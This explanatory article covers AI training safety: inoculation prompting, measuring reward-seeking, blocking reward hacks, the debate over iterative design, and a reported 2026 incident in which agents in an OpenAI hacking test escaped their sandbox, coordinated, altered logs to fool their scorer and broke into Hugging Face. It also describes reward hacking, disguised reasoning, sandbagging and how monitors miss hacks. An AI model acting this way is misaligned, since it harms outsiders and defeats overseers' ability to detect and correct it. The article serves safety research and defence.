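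Restoring this prompt in testing raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. Telling the model to be funny when roleplaying also brought the persona back, as did telling it never to adopt unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, with the persona returning only for prompts very close to the original.

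Two other common remedies left similar gaps. When Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The rate was 25% when they asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Training on 10,000 helpful answers after the insecure code worked better. With the Python format, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

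These experiments fine-tuned models on examples, while Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences with a dataset of obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt was an instruction to lie about trivia but be truthful and helpful about everything else. They then restored the prompt and asked unrelated questions.

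| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | From another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From another model that reasoned first, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From another model that reasoned first, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Both differences seem to help, which may partly explain why inoculation worked so well at Anthropic. But most of the drop in the last three rows came before the researchers included any reasoning, so the reasoning may explain only part of the fall from 18.4% to 3.1%. Another model, Qwen3-32B, also did not clearly benefit from training on its own answers. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap in real training is unknown.

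There may be a trade-off between preventing the behaviour and keeping it from coming back. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that inoculated best were also the strongest triggers when reused later. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces. Similarity in internal state predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording, so measuring it could help developers find triggers that don't look dangerous.

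Another possible remedy is to train the model to ignore the trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that puts the inoculation prompt back and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt. The developer would still need to test other prompts, since the original wording is only one possible trigger.

### Whether the model is trying to please its grader

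A model can learn a particular trick, such as editing a test file, without learning to pursue reward in general. It can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

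The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, staff memos and training manuals. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other read the reverse. The documents left out how AI models behave, so that the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

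The contrast between the two sides was essential. In early experiments, the documents described only one side's preference, and models often assumed that the other side wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please the user. With opposite preferences, the researchers could measure reward-seeking as a difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, leaders want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leaders want f)

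Here f is some behaviour and R is how often the model shows it. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader.

The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise.

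| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as in the 87% case, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, even though its leaders supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

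Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to compare how much the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law influenced the model. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the late version followed the grader more than the early one did, while the balance between the other three changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

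Rewarding a model for cheating seems to strengthen its tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On one choice of style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

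The beliefs in this study were artificial and the tasks mostly short, but the o3 training run was real. The study's main weakness is that it examined only one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, since its training was different. But Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get their method to work, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

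### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

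Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task can earn rewards in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 equally common kinds, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts however many kinds there are, so its advantage over narrow tricks grows with the variety of tasks.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Even if reward-seeking was very unlikely at the start, enough variety could make it dominant by the end. Each time the starting probability fell tenfold, the variety needed grew by a roughly constant factor.

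Doing the task as intended also works in many environments, so training on a variety of them should favour it too. Reward-seeking scores higher only where the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want. Adding more tasks with equally faulty graders wouldn't solve the problem, so the developer would have to improve the graders. This part of the argument is fairly convincing, but the strength of the effect in large training runs is much less certain.

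### Blocking a known shortcut

Blocking a hack is the most direct way to stop training from rewarding it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares training with and without such a block. The model had to fix bugs in real software projects whose corrected code was already online. The team first removed later versions of the code and links to the original project. But as the model became more capable, it found other ways to retrieve the solution, including reconnecting its local copy of the code to the project's website.

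The team plotted SWE-bench Verified scores during training for both runs. Without the block, the model learned to use commands to find the published answer, so its score no longer measured its ability to fix bugs. With the block, its average number of steps per task grew from 50 to 130, which the team took as a sign that it was learning to handle longer tasks. The run with the block is therefore the better guide to progress, even if its scores are lower.

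The block was a simple rule that stopped any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word associated with downloading, and returned an explanation to the model. The team then read records of the model's work and found that cheating had effectively disappeared. But a keyword rule can miss a cheating method that nobody thought to list, and so can people reading the records.

The Qwen team left some internet access in place because the model needed it to install software and read documentation. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used stricter isolation to keep the model away from published fixes and from other versions of the software that might contain them. Xiaomi also had an agent search for ways to cheat, closed the gaps it found and ran the agent again. This is a good way to find hacks before training rewards them, although the agent may miss some.

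Blocking a shortcut during training also keeps a model from getting better at using it. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the training environment blocked a coding model's attempts to look up solutions. When the researchers lifted the block, the model did slightly worse, probably because it had never learned to use the shortcut well. But it had still tried to cheat on its own, so cheating badly doesn't show that a model isn't inclined to cheat.

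### What each response teaches when some hacks get through

Developers can prevent hacks, penalise them or present them to the model as permitted. No developer will find every hack, so it matters what the model learns from the ones they miss.

| Response | Lesson from a hack the developer catches | Lesson from a hack the developer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | This method does not work | Another method does |
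| Penalty | This method costs reward | Hacks that escape detection pay |
| Permission | The instructions allow this | The same, if the permission is broad enough |

A penalty can work well on average and still fail on the hacks that matter most. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1, a detected hack costs c, and the monitor detects a share d of hacks. If undetected hacks always pass and honest work succeeds with probability q, cheating pays when

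(1 − d) − d·c > q

With d = 0.8, c = 1 and q = 0.1, a hack earns an average of −0.6 and honest work earns 0.1, so training should discourage cheating. But this 0.8 may be an average over some hacks that the monitor always catches and others that it never catches. For the second kind, d is zero and cheating earns 1. Training then moves the model from the first kind to the second, so the monitor flags fewer hacks and cheating appears to be going away.

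A second monitor not used in training could reveal such a shift. The Qwen team's earlier test of a penalty used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to count them.

Forbidding cheating in the prompt is weaker still, because when a hack succeeds, training also rewards the model for disobeying. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested prohibitions on four small open models whose prompts included information about possible hacks. The prohibitions delayed cheating and made it less common but did not prevent it. The models' written reasoning often disguised what they were doing. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

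Giving a model permission to cheat avoids teaching it to disobey, and can cover hacks that the developer has not discovered. But it lets the model practise cheating, and some prompts may bring the behaviour back. Permission is also hard to combine with a penalty for cheating, because a model penalised for something its instructions allow may learn that it can't trust them.

The chemistry company should first fix the judge so that senseless controls, a known hack, earn nothing. It could then use an inoculation prompt in case the judge has other weaknesses, and keep its best monitor out of the reward. Afterwards, it should test the model on agent tasks as well as chats, including tasks that resemble the training environment and prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt. If it tests only with ordinary questions, it could miss the situations in which the model learned to cheat.

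## Deciding whether another round is acceptable

Once the chemistry company has repaired its judge and tested its model for bad habits, it must decide whether to train for another round. Trying again is often the best way to find the remaining faults, as long as people notice failures and can undo the damage. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how far developers can count on these conditions.

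### The dispute over learning from failure

Most engineers build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that if this also works for advanced AI, humanity will probably survive, because companies fix visible faults anyway. He concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where this approach fails.

Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook. He compares it to a software company that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers make the programs fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as many problems as before.

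People may also not know which faults to look for. Someone could ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works and publish the plans without asking whether the design could be used to make a bomb. Other faults appear too late for testing to catch. The harm from leaded petrol took decades of widespread use to show up, so no short laboratory test could have revealed it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", because if an AI has the wrong goals and is powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody will be left to correct it. They can train the AI only where failure is survivable, and must then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where failure would be fatal.

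In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but argues that people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can study small-scale versions of the problems, and he expects AI to speed up research greatly before any AI can easily overpower humanity. He worries more about institutions, since nothing forces a company to solve a safety problem before it builds the next model.

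Wentworth's starting point is close to true by definition, because people who can see and fix every fatal fault will not die of one. But it leaves open how often people can do this. A commenter objected that the essay treats iteration as either working or failing, when a method can fix some problems and hide others. Wentworth replied that he thinks relying on iteration to make advanced AI safe will fail with probability close to 1. His examples show that such failures are possible, but they don't support so high a probability.

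The evidence on hidden faults is mixed. When Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback, the models' wrong answers became more convincing, as Wentworth would expect. But the researchers detected this with a measure of correctness that they hadn't used in training. A fault is much more likely to stay hidden if every available check feeds into the reward.

Christiano's argument depends on weaker systems failing in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones. Reward hacking fits this assumption well, since simple game-playing programs did it long before coding agents existed. The argument is less convincing for failures that require abilities weak models lack, such as recognising a test and behaving well only during it. In a comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried about whether his disagreement with Christiano could be tested before the "mission-critical stage". If it can't,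 good results from weaker systems will fit both views, and developers will reach that stage without knowing which is right.

There may also be little time between a system that is useful for safety research and one that is dangerous. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could be gradual until AI can do research on its own, and then jump. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* asks whether people could start with a fairly capable AI that is mostly under control and carefully iterate toward one that reliably accepts correction. It takes the idea seriously but concludes that trying to build a superintelligence this way would probably fail.

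### From harmless tests to dangerous uses

Nobody in this dispute thinks every failure is fatal, so a developer has to work out what kind of failure a particular round could cause. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs, where misbehaviour cannot cause a catastrophe, from dangerous inputs, where it could. The developer can test the AI only on safe inputs and has to predict its behaviour on dangerous ones, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

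People can sometimes predict behaviour in situations they haven't tested. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed people on the moon. But AI is harder to predict, because developers can't always tell whether its behaviour on safe inputs was good, and it may be behaving well only to gain their trust. They also can't test situations that don't exist yet, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer.

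The number of safe inputs also shrinks as a model becomes more capable. A sandbox that contains a model with weak programming skills may not contain an expert hacker, so a test that was harmless for one model can be dangerous for the next. Each more capable model therefore requires another leap from safe inputs to dangerous ones, although an earlier success is some evidence that the method works.

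Carlsmith suggests studying similar leaps that stay within safe inputs. For example, the chemistry company could train its agent without any way to order chemicals, then give it access to a fake ordering system and see whether it stays within its budget. If it overspends, the company finds the problem before the agent can place real orders, though staying within budget would not prove that the agent is safe with a real system.

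Carlsmith points out that once safety is secure, there is often more room to fail and try again at getting useful work out of a model. The chemistry company can tolerate hundreds of bad research plans if all they do is waste an expert's afternoon. Being hard to check doesn't by itself make a task too dangerous to iterate on, because the danger depends on what a failed attempt can do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

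In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models, including a research model that it never planned to release. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, and it wrongly believed that the test was contained. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates.

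| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and going online |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity in a hacking test. On-call staff advise that they do not need to stop the test |
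| 4–5 July | Agents overload the shared service, and staff discover that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It connects them to the attack and announces its involvement |
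| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the research model |

OpenAI could have stopped after any of three warnings, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Rogero and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) both report that it went on training the model after the last one. OpenAI's report mentions only that its hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but it dates the end of the model's training to 25 July. In all of these accounts, OpenAI closed the routes it had found and kept running a model that had learned to look for new ones.

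According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the July response did not understand the importance of the messages that another team had noticed in May. OpenAI now says it should have acted sooner on some early signals. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the start of a New York Times report on an even earlier warning, in which two employees told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

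Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied private code and some private data. They also misused a few accounts and systems belonging to other companies' customers.

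OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they thought the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

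More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Some agents refused, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on and had sometimes earned a reward.

The incident partly supports Christiano, because the problem first appeared in a form that people could have studied without anyone outside being harmed. It also fits his worry about institutions, because OpenAI did not act on what its staff had seen. Wentworth's concern about visibility applies too, since the leaders who could have stopped the tests did not know what another team knew.

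One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning "might be the last one we get". Later agents may leave less evidence. These agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning, but they also tried to alter the records of their actions to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

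OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, credits the company with an earlier safety pause, when it took a misaligned internal model offline for months while it developed new safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

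OpenAI's new rules require staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would have mattered on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had decided that it needed to stop. OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence about how well the monitor would catch a different kind of attack.

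### Six conditions for another round

These arguments and the events of July suggest six conditions to check before each round. The developer should also decide in advance what would show that a condition has failed.

| Condition | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|
| People will notice a failure in time | Staff learned of an earlier failure by accident or from a victim, or the checks take longer than the harm would |
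| The developer can reverse the harm | An attempt can publish private data, spend money or damage other people's systems |
| Attempts stay contained | An earlier attempt got out, or the agents can reach a shared service |
| A held-out check remains untouched | Someone has used it to choose between versions of the model, or its questions have entered the training data |
| Training does not strengthen harmful habits | Cheating or attempts to get past restrictions become more common from one saved version to the next |
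| Safeguards match the ability that training may bring out | Testers can get past them, or nobody has tested them since the model improved |

The faster a failure does harm, the sooner people need to notice it. If a model trains every night and experts report once a month, about thirty rounds can build on a fault before anyone sees it. That may be tolerable for bad research plans. But at Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so even a daily review could have been too late. The warning also has to reach someone with the authority to stop the run.

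Deleting a bad version of the model does not reverse everything it did. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but nobody can be sure of retrieving private data once others have copied it. Some of the harm also falls on outsiders who never agreed to the experiment, so a developer that counts only its own losses will run too many rounds.

Small risks add up over many rounds. If each round has a probability c of a serious escape, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in n rounds is

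1 − (1 − c)^n

A 0.1% risk of escape per round gives a 63% chance of at least one escape over 1,000 rounds. By the same rule as for audits that find no errors, 1,000 rounds without an escape are still consistent with a risk of about 0.3% per round. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000 rounds would be 95%. The real risk could be even higher, because the model may have become better at escaping since the earlier rounds. The developer should therefore have skilled people and other models try to break out of the sandbox, as well as counting past escapes.

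The held-out check should monitor what the agent does as well as test the finished work. Rewarding a model for a clean monitor report can teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

A model's habits can change even while its score looks good, so the developer should test saved versions throughout the run. The tests should cover more than the original shortcut, because rewarded cheating can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. They should also include broken or impossible tasks, and the model should get credit for reporting the problem and stopping. OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward this behaviour.

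If a habit gets worse, the developer needs to find out why before continuing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the training data to see how the result changes.

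OpenAI had a good reason to turn off safeguards in July, since they would have hidden some of the ability it wanted to measure. But this left the sandbox as the main barrier against unusually capable hackers. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make attacks on its systems more than a hundred times rarer. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, though so few might never have organised an attack.

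### Why a plateau does not bound the risk

To choose strong enough safeguards, a developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do. Suppose the chemistry company pays a security team to train a copy of its agent to break out of a test sandbox. The copy's success rate rises to 5% and stays there for a week. The agent can therefore succeed at least 5% of the time, and it may still be able to do better, because only this particular training has stopped helping.

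According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the company would also have to show that if the model might underperform on the test, it is likely to underperform on the training tasks too, so that training has a chance to correct it. The company would then need to show that the training score penalises underperformance and that training can find and reinforce better performance.

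On hard-to-check tasks, a plateau in scores may reflect the limit of the judge's ability instead of the model's. If a judge gives 8 out of 10 to both an adequate plan and a brilliant one, training doesn't favour the brilliant one. Experts can help by spending much longer evaluating a few attempts. Redwood Research gives the example of a person taking a week to evaluate what an agent did in five minutes.

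Human demonstrations can also set the limit too low. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent that copied the experts' way of working might do worse than one that used its own.

Sometimes the training never finds a success to reinforce. Suppose the agent would break out once in 100,000 attempts. In 10,000 training attempts, the chance of seeing no success at all is

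(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 90%

The score would probably stay at zero, and the company might think the agent lacked the ability. Yet if the company then used the agent a million times, it could expect about ten successes. More training can also end a plateau suddenly, as it did in the puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues.

A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an essay, Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on a test task about secretly cooperating with other models, the training may never correct it. Training would more easily remove sandbagging on many tasks, while sandbagging on a few could make the model's results look suspiciously uneven. Redwood judged the models of the time incapable of such targeted sandbagging. That is no longer a safe assumption,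 given how much the agents in July reasoned about their scorer.

Elicitation gives a better upper limit on what a person could do with a model. If 100 full-time experts try and fail to get dangerous help from it, one amateur will probably fail too. Redwood Research notes that this holds only while the model and the methods stay the same. The experts have to try again when there is a new tool or training technique.

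People also have to keep using the model in the same way. In July, agents pooled their discoveries, and some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. A test of isolated agents would therefore have underestimated what they could do together.

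The chemistry company should use several elicitation methods, including groups of agents, and plan for an agent more capable than any of them reveals. Its safeguards are too weak if they would fail against an agent only slightly more capable than the tests indicate.

### Another night of proof search

Suppose a team wants to run its model for another night to search for a Lean proof of a conjecture. Experts have checked the formal statement. The model runs on an isolated machine, and its weights do not change during the search.

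Most failures will be harmless because Lean rejects an invalid proof within minutes or hours, and an unsuccessful night wastes only computing time. The search might find a bug in Lean's kernel and use it to "prove" the conjecture, so the team should run every accepted proof through a second kernel that the search never uses. If the team runs this check before publishing, it only has to delete any false proof it finds.

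Even for a mathematics problem, a sandbox built for harmless student code would not be enough, because a model that can write thousands of lines of Lean may also be good at attacking computers. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they could use a shared service that was connected to it. The team should install all the software in advance, disconnect the machine from every network, and copy out only the finished proof. It should then compile that proof in another sandbox.

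The conjecture may be false, which would make the task impossible. That matters less here because the search does not train the model and has a fixed time limit. If the team later trained on the accepted proofs, it would have to check whether attempts to exploit the kernel were becoming more common. It could also give credit for disproving false statements, as AlphaProof's training did.

With these precautions, another night is clearly acceptable. The team should stop if the two kernels give different results or if the model tries to access anything outside its machine. Ten nights without progress may be a good reason to spend the money elsewhere, but they don't show that the model can't prove the conjecture.

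### Another round for an agent on the internet

The chemistry company has a harder decision. It wants to train its agent to write research plans while using the live internet. The agent can run code, log in to databases and write to suppliers. A language model scores the finished plans.

Suppose the round has 10,000 attempts, and one in a thousand harms someone outside the company, perhaps by using a password that the agent found online. The company should expect about ten such incidents. The judge sees only the plans, so it would reward a plan based on stolen data as highly as one made without it. People might not notice the theft, the company could not fully reverse it, and training would make such thefts more common.

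The company has one good check, since its experts can still review thirty plans that weren't used in training. But they would read only the plans, not the record of what the agent did to produce them. No one has measured how well the agent could attack other systems either, so the company can't know whether its safeguards are strong enough.

The company should not run this round. A better judge would improve the plans but would not protect anyone outside the company. Most of the training could use saved copies of web pages and databases, with fake suppliers to answer messages. Each agent should have its own machine, with no shared storage where it could leave notes for other agents. The company could plant fake passwords to see whether the agent uses them, and include tasks with missing data to see whether it admits it can't finish. A separate monitor should examine the agent's actions without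 affecting the reward.

If the agent behaves well during this training, the company could try a fixed version on the live internet. It might start with fifty attempts in which the agent can only read public pages, and require a person to approve any message or login. This is still the kind of leap Carlsmith describes, because the agent may have noticed that the earlier websites were fake. An agent with a failure rate of about 6% could also get through fifty attempts without failing, so the company should add new permissions slowly.

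Before the trial starts, the organisation running it should decide that one unauthorised login will end the trial. It should also name someone who can stop the trial without asking the people responsible for the release date.
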